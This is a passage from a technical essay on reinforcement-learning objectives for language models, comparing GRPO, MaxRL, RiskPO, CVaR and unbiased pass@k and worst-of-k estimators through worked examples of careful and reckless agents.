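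The criticism of GRPO also depends on group size. Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026) object in *SoftmaxGRPO* that GRPO's weight diverges as $p$ approaches 1. This is true in the limit of large groups, but with eight rollouts, Davis and Recht's sum gives a weight that ranges only from 1.86 at $p=0.5$ to $\sqrt7 \approx 2.65$ as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

Davis and Recht also solve the reverse problem of finding a rule for a chosen function. For each polynomial in $p$ of degree up to $n$, there is a rule that matches it exactly with $n$ responses. A group of eight can therefore match $p^8$, the expected reward of the worst of eight responses. Entropic risk contains a logarithm and CVaR has a kink, so neither is a polynomial and a finite group can only approximate them.

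For other functions, they suggest setting the gap $b_s - a_s$ to $h'(s/(n-1))$, which becomes accurate for smooth functions as the group grows. For CVaR at 0.05 with eight rollouts, the gap is 20 if all seven other responses are correct and zero otherwise. Training then maximizes $2.5\,p^8$, which is 2.5 times the expected lowest reward among eight responses. At $p = 0.9$ this gives the gradient a weight of 9.6, whereas the true CVaR gives it zero weight. This may be an improvement in practice, since training at least gets a signal, but it is a different objective.

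### How GRPO moves one success rate

With a 0/1 reward, even the course of training on a prompt can be written in terms of success rates. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses GRPO with a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, as in *DeepSeekMath*. The analysis leaves out clipping and assumes that each round finds the best possible policy.

The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the reference probability of each response by the exponential of its advantage divided by $\kappa$, the strength of the penalty. GRPO's advantages are $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a correct response and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for an incorrect one, a gap of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. One round therefore gives

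$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}}\right).$$

Mroueh adds a small constant under the square root to avoid division by zero. If the reference model's success rate is 0.20 and $\kappa = 1$, the success rate jumps to 0.75 in the first round, falls to 0.72 and then 0.70, and settles at about 0.68. It overshoots because the gap between the advantages is larger at 0.20 than at the success rates that follow.

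The exponential factor is always above 1, so if the process settles, it settles at a higher success rate than the reference model's. But if the reference model never succeeds, the success rate stays at zero.

Mroueh tested the theory by training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, with 50 samples per test question. The average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%, and prompts that started at zero hardly moved, as predicted. But the experiment used $\kappa = 0.1$, for which the formula multiplies the odds of success by at least $e^{20}$. The trained model should therefore almost always solve any prompt that it sometimes solved before training. Measured success rates moved towards the predicted values but didn't reach them, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors. One pass of gradient training probably doesn't get close enough to the ideal optimum that the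 theory assumes.

### Does the choice of function matter?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the mean. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard classification losses, neither of which is better in general. On a single question, the same policy maximises every increasing function. With many questions, a sufficiently flexible model that reaches the global optimum will solve them all, whichever function it was trained to maximise.

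Models in training are far from that optimum, though, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives evidence that the function matters along the way. Its method, MaxRL, targets $\log p$, using the expansion

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}, \qquad \nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k.$$

The mean objective keeps only the first term. Averaging the gradients of the correct responses among $n$ gives an unbiased estimate of the first $n$ terms, so larger groups change the objective as well as reducing noise. In practice, MaxRL uses the advantage $(R_i - \bar R)/\bar R$ and skips groups without a success, which leaves $n-1$ terms. It changes one line of GRPO's code, to divide by the mean instead of the standard deviation. Because pass@$k$ is best-of-$k$, MaxRL is a mixture of risk-seeking objectives.

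The clearest experiment treats ImageNet classification as a reinforcement learning problem with a reward of 1 for the right class. Training on the mean reward made no real progress, while MaxRL with enough rollouts closely followed ordinary supervised training, which maximises $\log p$ exactly. The difference comes from the size of the updates. An untrained classifier is right about once in a thousand attempts, and at that success rate the factor scaling the update is 0.001 for the mean and 0.999 for the logarithm.

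MaxRL also did better on maze navigation, where a 3-million-parameter model trained with four rollouts per maze outperformed one trained using RLOO with 128. On mathematics, Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters had similar or better single-attempt accuracy with MaxRL than with GRPO. The gain was larger over repeated attempts, as one would expect from an objective built from pass@$k$. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to match GRPO.

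SoftmaxGRPO interpolates between the two functions. It gives each response a share of the group's weight in proportion to $\exp(R_i/\tau)$, then multiplies that share by $n$ and subtracts 1 to get the advantage. The objective is nearly the mean when the temperature $\tau$ is large and becomes MaxRL's when $\tau$ is small. In large groups, the update follows the gradient of $\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(R/\tau)]$, which is, up to a constant factor, entropic risk with a positive $\beta = 1/\tau$. When both methods trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same exact rewards, SoftmaxGRPO scored 75.8% on GSM8K and GRPO scored 73.5%. On a harder mathematics set, they scored 51.8% and 50.9%.

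Like F-GRPO, these methods give less weight to rare failures. On GSM8K, prompts with success rates of at least 0.9 accounted for 36.4% of the gradient under GRPO and 10.0% under SoftmaxGRPO. Mahrooghi and colleagues choose prompts before sampling any responses. A small model predicts how much the rewards for each prompt will vary, and training mostly uses prompts with success rates near one half. On a set of over three million problems, five models trained this way reached GRPO's final accuracy in 28% to 64% fewer steps. This is a sensible way to learn mathematics quickly, but for an agent that completes a task 98% of the time and destroys data otherwise, it would leave out the prompts that a cautious developer most wants to keep.

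### RiskPO: several questions in one score

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, accept that a single 0/1 reward carries too little information for a risk measure, so they score several questions together to try to get a richer distribution. They treat the hardest problems, where GRPO often gets no signal, as the lower tail of the reward distribution and want training to concentrate on them.

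RiskPO samples ten responses to each of five questions. It shuffles the responses into ten bundles, each with one response per question, and scores each bundle by its number of correct answers, from 0 to 5. The objective, mixed value at risk, weights the worst 20% of bundle scores by 1.5, the next 60% by 1, and the best 20% by 0.

The thresholds for these ranges are the 0.2 and 0.8 quantiles of the bundle score. RiskPO keeps a running estimate $q$ of each. After every batch it applies

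$$q \leftarrow q + \gamma\,\big(\tau - \text{share of bundle scores below } q\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the quantile level and $\gamma$ a step size. Suppose the estimates are 2 and 3. Bundles with at least three correct answers get an advantage of 0, and bundles with two, one and no correct answers get −1, −2.5 and −4. All five responses in a bundle share its advantage, so a correct answer among four wrong ones counts as −2.5. A clipped update like PPO's follows, with one probability ratio per response.

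Ren and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation on mathematics and tested it on six benchmarks. RiskPO's average accuracy was 46.65%, compared with 43.87% for DAPO, 40.41% for GRPO and 39.97% for Dr. GRPO. Part of its lead over DAPO comes from two 30-question competition sets, where the lead amounts to one question on one set and two on the other. RiskPO's gains over GRPO were smaller on a coding benchmark (26.8% against 25.8%) and on geometry problems with images (54.5% against 53.7%). RiskPO also kept the policy's outputs more varied during training.

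The theorem that gives the method's gradient assumes that the return distribution has a continuous density that is positive at the two quantiles. A bundle of five 0/1 rewards doesn't meet this assumption, because it has only six possible scores. The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula still yields the same gradient for discrete returns, except at the isolated success rates where a quantile jumps from one score to the next.

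More seriously, bundling doesn't restore the missing information. A single response to a randomly drawn question is correct with probability $\bar p$, the average success rate over the training set. If the questions in a bundle are drawn independently, the bundle score has a binomial distribution with five trials and success probability $\bar p$. By the argument for a single prompt, any law-invariant risk measure of that score depends only on $\bar p$, and increasing the measure means increasing the mean reward.

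One model might solve every question half the time, while another always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. Both score 0 on a random bundle of five questions with probability 1/32. The size of this tail can't distinguish the two models because it combines the difficulty of the questions with the risk from randomness in the model's answers.

The individual updates don't give hard questions more weight either. With thresholds of 2 and 3, getting a question right raises its bundle's advantage by 1.5 if the other four questions produced zero or one correct answer, by 1 if they produced two, and by 0 if they produced more. The other four are drawn at random regardless of the question's difficulty, so at $\bar p = 0.5$ every question gets the same average weight, 0.84. Computing the objective separately for each question, as Liu and colleagues do in their per-prompt CVaR, would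 even work against the stated aim, because questions with success rates below 0.2 would get no weight and those above 0.8 would get the most.

These calculations describe the expected update with randomly formed bundles, before clipping has any effect. Dr. GRPO has the same expected direction, so something else must explain why it scores almost seven points lower. RiskPO clips differently, gives no response a positive advantage, and still pushes the policy away from sampled answers when every answer to a question is wrong. Any of these differences may help keep outputs varied.

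The ablations fit this reading. On two easier benchmarks, the average was 68.25% with bundles of five, 65.80% without bundling and 66.55% for GRPO, so bundling appears to help in practice. A version that gave extra weight to the best scores did worse than the risk-averse one and lost variety quickly. But both versions have the same expected direction as the mean, so neither comparison shows that risk aversion caused the gain.

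### A harmless error and a destroyed database both score 0

A pass/fail checker discards the severity of a failure before the reward reaches any training method. An agent that leaves a support ticket open and an agent that deletes the customer table both get 0. Mroueh describes how this works for code, where a whole set of unit tests may produce a single 0 or 1.

A clumsy policy completes its task with probability 0.98 and otherwise does nothing. With 0/1 rewards, it has the same return distribution as the reckless policy, which also succeeds with probability 0.98 but loses data in the other 2% of episodes, so every law-invariant measure gives the two policies the same value. If losing data instead returns −10 and doing nothing still returns 0, the clumsy policy has a mean of 0.98 and a CVaR at 0.05 of 0.60, while the reckless policy has a mean of 0.78 and a CVaR of −3.4.

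How the careful policy, which always returns 0.70, compares with the reckless policy depends entirely on the pass mark. If the checker accepts the careful policy's result, that policy has a success rate of 1 and scores at least as high as the reckless policy under every monotone measure. If the checker rejects the result as incomplete, the careful policy has a success rate of 0 and scores no higher than the reckless policy under any monotone measure. Choosing a lower $\alpha$ or a more negative $\beta$ can't correct a badly placed pass mark.

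Punishing all failures more harshly doesn't change the fact that the return distribution depends only on the success rate $p$. Plyusov and colleagues note that wrong answers typically get a reward of 0 or −1. With either value, or even with −1,000, there are only two possible returns. The distribution can reflect how severe a failure is only when different failures get different rewards.

### Rewards that restore a distribution

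The most direct remedy is a separate penalty for damage, such as −10 for lost data and 0 for an unfinished task. Risk measures can then rank agents differently from the mean. Suppose one agent fails harmlessly in 10% of episodes, and another loses data in 0.5% and otherwise succeeds. The second has the higher mean, 0.945 against 0.90, but at $\alpha = 0.05$ its CVaR is −0.10, while the first agent's is 0. With a 0/1 reward, their success rates would be 0.90 and 0.995, and every monotone measure that separates them would rank the second agent higher. The checker must be able to detect the damage, as Sakib's database comparison can.

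Subtracting reward for time, tokens or tool calls also spreads out the returns, including those of successful episodes. This makes it possible to penalise an agent that usually finishes in five calls but occasionally needs 200.

Partial credit is more common for written answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) argues that binary correctness is too coarse when a response meets some requirements and not others. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses scores on a list of criteria to reveal near misses, so that training can still favour the better responses in a group where all of them fail. But such scores usually have a floor. If a useless answer already gets the minimum, a harmful one can't score lower, so partial credit doesn't separate the worst answers, which a risk-averse trainer needs to tell apart.

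Rewards can also depend on confidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts a calibration penalty from the correctness score. With a squared-error penalty, a wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10% confidence, so overconfident mistakes form a lower tail of the return distribution.

However, a richer reward makes the training rules harder to analyse. With two possible returns, every rule that Davis and Recht consider performs gradient ascent on some function of $p$. Hernandez and colleagues show that this can fail with three possible returns. They use SoftmaxGRPO with groups of two and treat the probabilities of the three returns as coordinates. If the expected update were the gradient of an objective, two of its cross-derivatives would be equal, but in their example one is −1/15 and the other is 1/15. No function of the return distribution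 therefore has that update as its gradient, so for small groups one can no longer name an objective that the rule maximises.

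## What can be estimated without bias from n responses

Davis and Recht, like Hernandez and colleagues, start from a training rule and look for the objective it optimizes. One can also start from an objective and ask whether it can be estimated without bias from a group of $n$ responses. An estimate is unbiased if its average over many groups equals the true value. Each prompt gets only a few rollouts per step, but a training run contains many thousands of groups, so random errors largely cancel while a bias remains.

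### How many draws a property needs

A property of the return distribution has an unbiased estimate from $n$ independent draws only if it is the expected value of some function of at most $n$ draws. The smallest number of draws that suffices is called the property's degree. The theory goes back to *The Theory of Unbiased Estimation* (Halmos, 1946). *Unbiased Estimation in Convex Families* (Bickel and Lehmann, 1969) extended the notion of degree to a wider class of problems.

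The mean has degree one, because a single return is an unbiased estimate of it. The variance has degree two, because half the squared difference between two returns is an unbiased estimate of it. The expected best or worst of $k$ returns has degree $k$. When the group is larger than the degree, a trainer can apply the estimator to every subset whose size equals the degree and average the results, which keeps the estimate unbiased and makes it less noisy. For the variance, this gives the usual formula, which divides by $n-1$.

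For binary returns, Davis and Recht's training rules can match only polynomials in $p$ exactly. The same limit applies to estimates, so some measures have no degree at all. Let $h_s$ be the estimate that a group with $s$ successes produces. Its expected value is

$$\sum_{s=0}^{n} h_s \binom{n}{s} p^s (1-p)^{n-s},$$

which is a polynomial in the success rate $p$ of degree at most $n$, whatever the numbers $h_s$ are. CVaR at a level $\alpha$ below 1 is zero for every $p$ up to $1-\alpha$ and then rises in a straight line to 1. A polynomial that is zero on a whole interval is zero everywhere, so no polynomial matches CVaR, and no group size gives an unbiased estimate. VaR fails for the same reason. Entropic risk fails because its derivative in $p$ is a constant divided by a linear function of $p$, while the derivative of a polynomial is another polynomial.

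| Measure | Value for a 0/1 return | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $p$ | 1 |
| Exponential moment | $1-p+pe^{\beta}$ | 1 |
| Mean minus $\lambda$ × variance | $p-\lambda p(1-p)$ | 2 |
| Worst of $k$ | $p^k$ | $k$ |
| Best of $k$ | $1-(1-p)^k$ | $k$ |
| Entropic risk | $\frac1\beta\log(1-p+pe^\beta)$ | No number suffices |
| VaR, CVaR | Step, kink | No number suffices |

A group of $n$ responses can estimate a spectral measure without bias exactly when the measure's weight function $\phi(u)$ is a polynomial of degree at most $n-1$. This is because the expected value of the $i$-th lowest of $n$ returns is a weighted average of quantiles whose weight function is a polynomial of degree $n-1$, and linear combinations of these polynomials give every polynomial of degree up to $n-1$. CVaR cannot be estimated without bias for any $n$, because its weight function drops abruptly from $1/\alpha$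 to zero and so is not a polynomial.

The obstacle for CVaR is the threshold $\eta$ in the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula. If the trainer sets $\eta$ from earlier batches, the remaining expression has degree one, but its value is below the true CVaR unless $\eta$ is optimal.

The logarithm in entropic risk makes its gradient hard to estimate without bias. The gradient is $\nabla\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]$ divided by $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]$, and a group can estimate the numerator without bias. The moment $\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]$ in the denominator only changes the prompt's weight relative to others. A trainer could leave it out, but the weights would then be very uneven. At $\beta=-1$ the moment is about 441 for the reckless policy and 0.50 for the careful one, so prompts with occasional disasters would dominate the batch.

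These results assume a fixed $n$. If the trainer instead keeps sampling until the first success, the number of attempts is an unbiased estimate of $1/p$, which isn't a polynomial in $p$. But most group methods fix $n$ in advance because it makes batches easier to schedule.

### Estimating pass@k and its gradient

The best-studied measure of higher degree is pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. Inserting the group's success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives an estimate that is too low on average, because the function is concave in $p$. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derive the standard unbiased estimate by averaging over subsets. Suppose $c$ of the $n$ responses are correct. Any $k$ of the responses are $k$ independent draws, so whether they include a correct one is an unbiased estimate. Of the $\binom nk$ possible subsets, $\binom{n-c}{k}$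 contain only wrong answers, so the average over all subsets is

$$\rho(n,c,k) = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom nk}.$$

With two correct responses out of eight and $k=4$, this is $1-15/70 = 0.79$, whereas inserting the success rate of 0.25 gives 0.68.

The method needs $n \geq k$, as does any unbiased estimator of pass@$k$, so eight responses are too few to estimate pass@16 without bias. Pass@$k$ is a polynomial in $p$ of degree exactly $k$, but the expected value of any estimate from $n$ responses is a polynomial of degree at most $n$. Two polynomials that agree for every $p$ between 0 and 1 must be identical, so when $n<k$ the expected value can't equal pass@$k$ for every $p$.

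The gradient follows from the same subsets. Multiplying the estimate by the sum of the responses' log-probability gradients gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of pass@$k$. A subset that doesn't contain response $i$ is independent of it, so its result acts as a baseline for that response and cancels on average. What remains is the fraction of all subsets that contain both response $i$ and a correct answer. A fraction $k/n$ of subsets contains response $i$. If the response is correct, all of these count, so its weight is $k/n$. If it is wrong, one of the other $k-1$ responses must be correct, which gives a weight of

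$$\frac kn\,\rho(n-1,c,k-1).$$

In the example, the correct responses get a weight of 0.50 and the wrong ones 0.36. With five correct responses out of eight, every subset of four contains a correct one, so all eight responses get 0.50 and the weights don't favour correct responses over wrong ones.

In *RSPO*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) derive a different weighting for the same gradient. Wrong answers get a weight of zero, and correct ones get $k$ times the ratio $\binom{n-c}{k-1}/\binom{n-1}{k-1}$. This ratio estimates the probability that $k-1$ other attempts would all fail. Both weightings are unbiased, so they can differ only in how noisy they are.

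For large groups, Walder and Karkhanis give the variance of the pass@$k$ estimate as about $k^2p(1-p)^{2k-1}/n$. Exchanging success and failure gives the variance for the worst of $k$. At $p=0.98$ and $k=8$, it is about 48 times the variance of the ordinary success rate, because the worst of eight changes about 6.9 times as fast as $p$ does, and 6.9 squared is about 48. With binary rewards, the group contains the same information about $p$ whichever measure the trainer computes from it, so the larger variance does not reflect a loss of information.

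### Best of k with graded returns

The subset argument also works for returns other than 0 and 1. Sort the returns from lowest to highest as $R_{(1)} \leq \dots \leq R_{(n)}$. The $i$-th is the best of a subset if the other $k-1$ members come from the $i-1$ returns below it, so the unbiased estimate of the expected best of $k$ is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom nk}\,R_{(i)}.$$

The simplest gradient estimate treats $k$ responses as one unit and gives each of them the highest return in the set. A bad response is then reinforced for appearing next to a good one, which Zhang, Gao and colleagues call "hitchhiking". If one of two rollouts returns 1 and the other loses data and returns −10, both get a weight of 1. The estimate is still unbiased, because a companion's return acts on average as a baseline, but it wastes samples. Zhang, Gao and colleagues instead weight each response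 by its marginal contribution, which is how much it raises the maximum return of the other $k-1$. The successful rollout then gets a weight of 11 and the one that lost data gets 0.

Marginal contributions are never negative, so every sampled response is either reinforced or ignored. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, point out that the estimator Walder and Karkhanis used in their language-model experiments has this property. Its gradient is unbiased, but its advantages have a positive mean, which adds noise. Subtracting the average score of the other responses from the score of response $i$, as RLOO does, would center the advantages but introduce a bias, because the other scores depend partly on response $i$.

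Takashiro and colleagues remove the offset without bias by using the advantage $u_i - v_i$. Here $u_i$ is the average best return over all subsets of size $k$ that contain response $i$, and $v_i$ is the average over those that don't. Since $v_i$ doesn't depend on response $i$, it is a valid baseline. The advantages in each group sum to zero. The method requires $k \leq n-1$ because $v_i$ needs at least one subset that leaves out response $i$.

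In simulated choices among a fixed set of actions, their estimator and the uncentred one both converged to the true gradient as the number of batches grew, while the error of the obvious remedy levelled off. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics with $k=2$. By the end of training, gradient variance, as estimated from the optimiser's running averages, was 77.4% lower than with the uncentred estimator. This estimate is only a proxy, and the two runs had different policies by then. Average pass@256 over five benchmarks was also 2.4% higher for this model and 5.2% higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although GRPO remained competitive when the model had only a few attempts.

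Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B on mathematics with 16 responses per problem. As expected, raising $k$ from 1 to 8 increased pass@16 from 42.6% to 48.4% and lowered single-attempt accuracy from 22.2% to 20.7%. An earlier method that ties $k$ to the group size, here 16, reached a pass@16 of only 44.8%, probably because its estimates are noisier. On an easy subset of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where ordinary training had stalled, the same change in $k$ raised even single-attempt accuracy, from 2% to 27%. The larger $k$ apparently helped the model find its first solutions.

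### The worst-of-k advantage

These papers aim at the best of $k$, but the lowest return is minus the highest of the negated returns, so reversing the weights gives a risk-averse version. The $i$-th lowest return is the worst of a subset if the other $k-1$ members come from the $n-i$ returns above it:

$$\hat W = \sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1} \frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom nk}\,R_{(i)}.$$

For eight returns and $k=4$, the weights from the lowest return upwards are 0.50, 0.29, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.01, and the three highest returns get zero.

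Let $\hat W_{-i}$ be the same estimate computed without response $i$. The difference between the average over subsets that contain the response and the average over those that don't is then

$$A_i = \frac nk\left(\hat W - \hat W_{-i}\right),$$

so a response's advantage is, up to a constant, the change it makes to the group's estimate. At $k=1$ this is the RLOO advantage. For larger $k$, the unbiased gradient estimate is $\frac kn\sum_i A_i\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$.

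Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, one reckless rollout loses data and returns −10, four careful ones return 0.70 and three reckless ones succeed. In the worst-of-4 column, $\hat W$ is $0.5\times(-10)+0.5\times0.70=-4.65$. Without the failed rollout, $\hat W$ would be 0.70, so the failed rollout's advantage is $2\times(-4.65-0.70)=-10.70$.

| Rollout | Return | RLOO | Worst of 2 | Worst of 4 | Best of 4 |
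|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost data (one) | −10 | −10.83 | −10.74 | −10.70 | −0.026 |
| Careful (four) | 0.70 | +1.40 | +1.49 | +1.53 | −0.026 |
| Reckless success (three) | 1 | +1.74 | +1.60 | +1.53 | +0.043 |

RLOO gives a reckless rollout that gets lucky a higher advantage than a careful one. Worst-of-4 gives them the same advantage, because neither is the worst of the four when the set contains a data loss, and when it doesn't, a careful rollout always sets the minimum at 0.70. Best-of-4 gives a rollout that lost the database the same advantage as a careful one when one of the other three succeeded recklessly, since neither improves on the best of those three.

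RLOO and worst-of-4 differ more in groups without a data loss. In a group with four careful and four successful reckless rollouts, RLOO gives each reckless rollout +0.17, while worst-of-4 gives it +0.009. When the model acts recklessly half the time, most groups are like this, and under RLOO their small rewards for recklessness outweigh the rare large penalties. Under worst-of-4 the penalties outweigh the rewards, so the expected gradient makes the model more careful.

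An unbiased gradient does not correct flaws in the objective. Once the model acts recklessly in more than about 90% of episodes, the exact worst-of-4 gradient makes it more reckless. The other three rollouts then usually return 1, so the minimum is whatever the fourth returns. That return averages 0.78 for a reckless rollout and 0.70 for a careful one. CVaR had the same problem when careful behaviour was rare.

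Dividing these advantages by their standard deviation would undo much of the benefit. The worst-of-4 column contains only two distinct values, so normalising it gives −2.65 and +0.38, the same values GRPO gives whenever one rollout fails and the other seven have equal returns. The group size also limits how far into the tail the measure can go. Computing this advantage for the worst of 20, which gives data loss roughly the same weight as CVaR at 0.05, requires at least 21 rollouts per prompt.

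### Advantage shaping as a surrogate reward

Many trainers multiply GRPO's advantages by a factor that favours hard prompts, which is called advantage shaping. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, independently reached Davis and Recht's conclusion that such rules maximise some function of the success rate. They call this function the surrogate reward, $F(p)$, and derive it for large groups.

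Suppose a rule multiplies the average log-probability gradient of the correct responses by $\omega_+(p)$ and that of the wrong ones by $-\omega_-(p)$. The average gradient over correct responses has expected value $\nabla p/p$, and over wrong ones it is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. The surrogate reward therefore satisfies

$$F'(p) = \frac{\omega_+(p)}{p}+\frac{\omega_-(p)}{1-p}.$$

For example, multiplying GRPO's advantages by $1-\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the group's success rate, gives the objective $F(p)=\arcsin\sqrt p+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. F-GRPO uses this factor when $\gamma=1$, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the Kimi 1.5 project had the same effect by sampling problems in proportion to $1-\hat p$. They read the formula as half of GRPO's objective plus a bonus for uncertain outcomes. The bonus is largest at $p=1/2$, but the sum increases up to $p=1$. If the bonus is instead the entropy of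 the outcome, with a coefficient above roughly 1.5, the objective is highest at a success rate below 1, so training stops before the model solves the prompt every time.

The same relation gives a recipe for new rules. Choose a function $F$ and set

$$A_i = F'(\hat p)\,(R_i-\hat p).$$

This takes one line in existing GRPO code, but it is generally biased in small groups, because $\hat p$ includes the response being weighted and $F'$ is usually curved. Thrampoulidis and colleagues acknowledge the bias and leave the effect of small groups to future work.

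The effect can be large for a risk-averse objective such as $F(p)=p^4$, the expected worst of four. The intended weight on a prompt's gradient is $4p^3$, which is 0.50 at $p=0.5$ and 3.76 at $p=0.98$. With groups of eight, the recipe's average weights over all possible groups are 0.56 and 2.24. The recipe therefore gives the reliable prompt four times the weight of the uncertain one, instead of the intended 7.5 times. One failure in a group of eight lowers $\hat p$ to 0.875, so the recipe gives the reliable prompt the weight of a much less reliable one. The worst-of-4 advantage avoids this error with almost no extra computation.

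### What bias costs

A biased estimate can still be consistent, meaning that its error vanishes as the group grows. The plug-in estimate of CVaR, which treats the sampled returns as the whole distribution, is one example. Its bias shrinks only with more rollouts for the same prompt, so if groups stay at eight, adding prompts or training steps does not reduce it.

Sometimes the bias only means that the trainer is maximising a similar objective. The average of the two lowest returns out of eight is the plug-in estimate of CVaR at 0.25. It is biased for CVaR but unbiased for the spectral measure with weights $\phi(u)=(1-u)^6(4+24u)$. These weights start at 4, as for CVaR at 0.25, and fall smoothly to zero, so the measure is coherent. For the reckless policy the two measures are close, at 0.122 and 0.120. A trainer who chose the level $\alpha$ by rough judgement loses nothing important by using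 the smooth version. The bias from GRPO's division by the standard deviation is harmful because it can reverse the ranking of policies.

An individual unbiased estimate can be far from the true value. Halmos remarked on a paradox in estimating the square of the mean. The product of two independent returns is an unbiased estimate of that square, but it is negative for returns of 1 and −10, and a square cannot be negative. For the reckless policy, the expected worst of four returns is 0.15, but about 85% of groups of eight give an estimate of exactly 1, and the rest give −4.5 or less.

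## Estimating the worst outcomes from small groups

No group size gives an unbiased estimate of CVaR. With the 8 or 16 rollouts per prompt common in language-model training, the bias can be large enough to change the objective.

### The CVaR policy gradient

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the standard gradient formula. The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula gives a short route to it. At the best threshold, a small change in the threshold leaves the expression the same to first order, so the gradient only has to account for how the policy changes the probabilities of the returns:

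$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\nu)\,\mathbf{1}[R\leq\nu]\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\nu$ is the VaR at level $\alpha$. A rollout above $\nu$ gets no weight, and a rollout below it gets a negative weight proportional to its shortfall.

The sample version replaces $\nu$ with an estimate $\hat\nu$, the $\lceil\alpha n\rceil$-th lowest of the $n$ returns ($\alpha n$ rounded up):

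$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n (R_i-\hat\nu)\,\mathbf{1}[R_i\leq\hat\nu]\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

The CVaR policy gradient requires the VaR as its baseline, whereas the ordinary policy gradient allows any constant. Adding 20 to every return, for example, leaves their ranking unchanged, and the reckless policy then returns 21, or 10 when it loses data. But if a trainer keeps the worst 5% of a large batch and reinforces those rollouts in proportion to their raw returns, training makes data loss more likely, because about 40% of the kept rollouts lost data, compared with 2% of all the policy's rollouts, and every kept rollout gets a positive weight. Tamar and colleagues show that the error from leaving out the VaR baseline can be arbitrarily large, and *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the same warning about any baseline that doesn't converge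 to the true quantile.

Chaudhary and colleagues trained language models on the lowest-return completions of a batch and took a similar shortcut, using a critic's prediction as the baseline in their PPO update. If the critic predicted the mean of the kept returns, −3.4 in the original units, a data loss would get −6.6 and a success +4.4. Training would still make data loss rarer in this example, at about 61% of the correct strength, but the method doesn't guarantee the right direction in general.

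### How many rollouts reach the tail

The sum in the sample version covers only about $\alpha n$ rollouts, and the rollout that sets the threshold $\hat\nu$ has no shortfall. At most $\lceil\alpha n\rceil - 1$ rollouts therefore get a non-zero weight, and ties at $\hat\nu$ can only lower this number.

| Group size | $\alpha=0.25$ | $\alpha=0.10$ | $\alpha=0.05$ | $\alpha=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
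| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 64 | 15 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 128 | 31 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 249 | 99 | 49 | 9 |

The gradient estimate is exactly zero when $\alpha n$ is 1 or less, because $\hat\nu$ is then the lowest return in the group and the formula subtracts that return from itself. A group of eight at $\alpha=0.05$ gives an estimate of zero even if one rollout returned −1,000. The finest level that a group can resolve is $1/n$. Below it, the empirical tail is a single rollout, so eight rollouts give the same CVaR estimate for $\alpha=0.10$ as for $\alpha=0.001$.

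Tamar and colleagues had far more data per update, training a Tetris player at $\alpha=0.05$ with 1,000 games per step. The player had a somewhat lower average score but higher scores in its worst games, mainly because it avoided deep wells, which help only when the right piece arrives. Chaudhary and colleagues, working with language models, used levels between 0.2 and 0.4.

A trainer can achieve the last row of the table by pooling rollouts across prompts. A batch of 128 prompts with eight rollouts each has 51 rollouts in its worst 5%. But the pooled CVaR is the average return of those 51 rollouts, so it mixes low returns from gambles with low returns from prompts that are merely hard.

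The estimate can also be zero because the tail is flat. Luo and Delage (2026) say in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that this problem is easy to overlook when one assumes continuous rewards. Sometimes zero is correct, as it is for 0/1 rewards with a success rate below 0.95. When a policy loses data in 2% of episodes, the true gradient isn't zero. But a group of 64 with four or more data losses still gives a zero estimate, because the fourth-lowest return is then −10 as well.

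### The chance of missing a disaster

The reckless policy loses data in 2% of episodes. A group of eight contains no data loss with probability $0.98^8 = 0.85$, and a group of 64 with probability 0.27. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one data loss, we need 149 rollouts. For a failure that occurs once in a thousand episodes, we need 2,995. In general, the number needed is about three divided by the failure rate. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) makes the same calculation for rare successes. If an outcome has probability $p$ and $np$ is small, a group of $n$ rollouts contains it with probability of about $np$, so if the failure rate halves, the group must double in size to keep the same chance.

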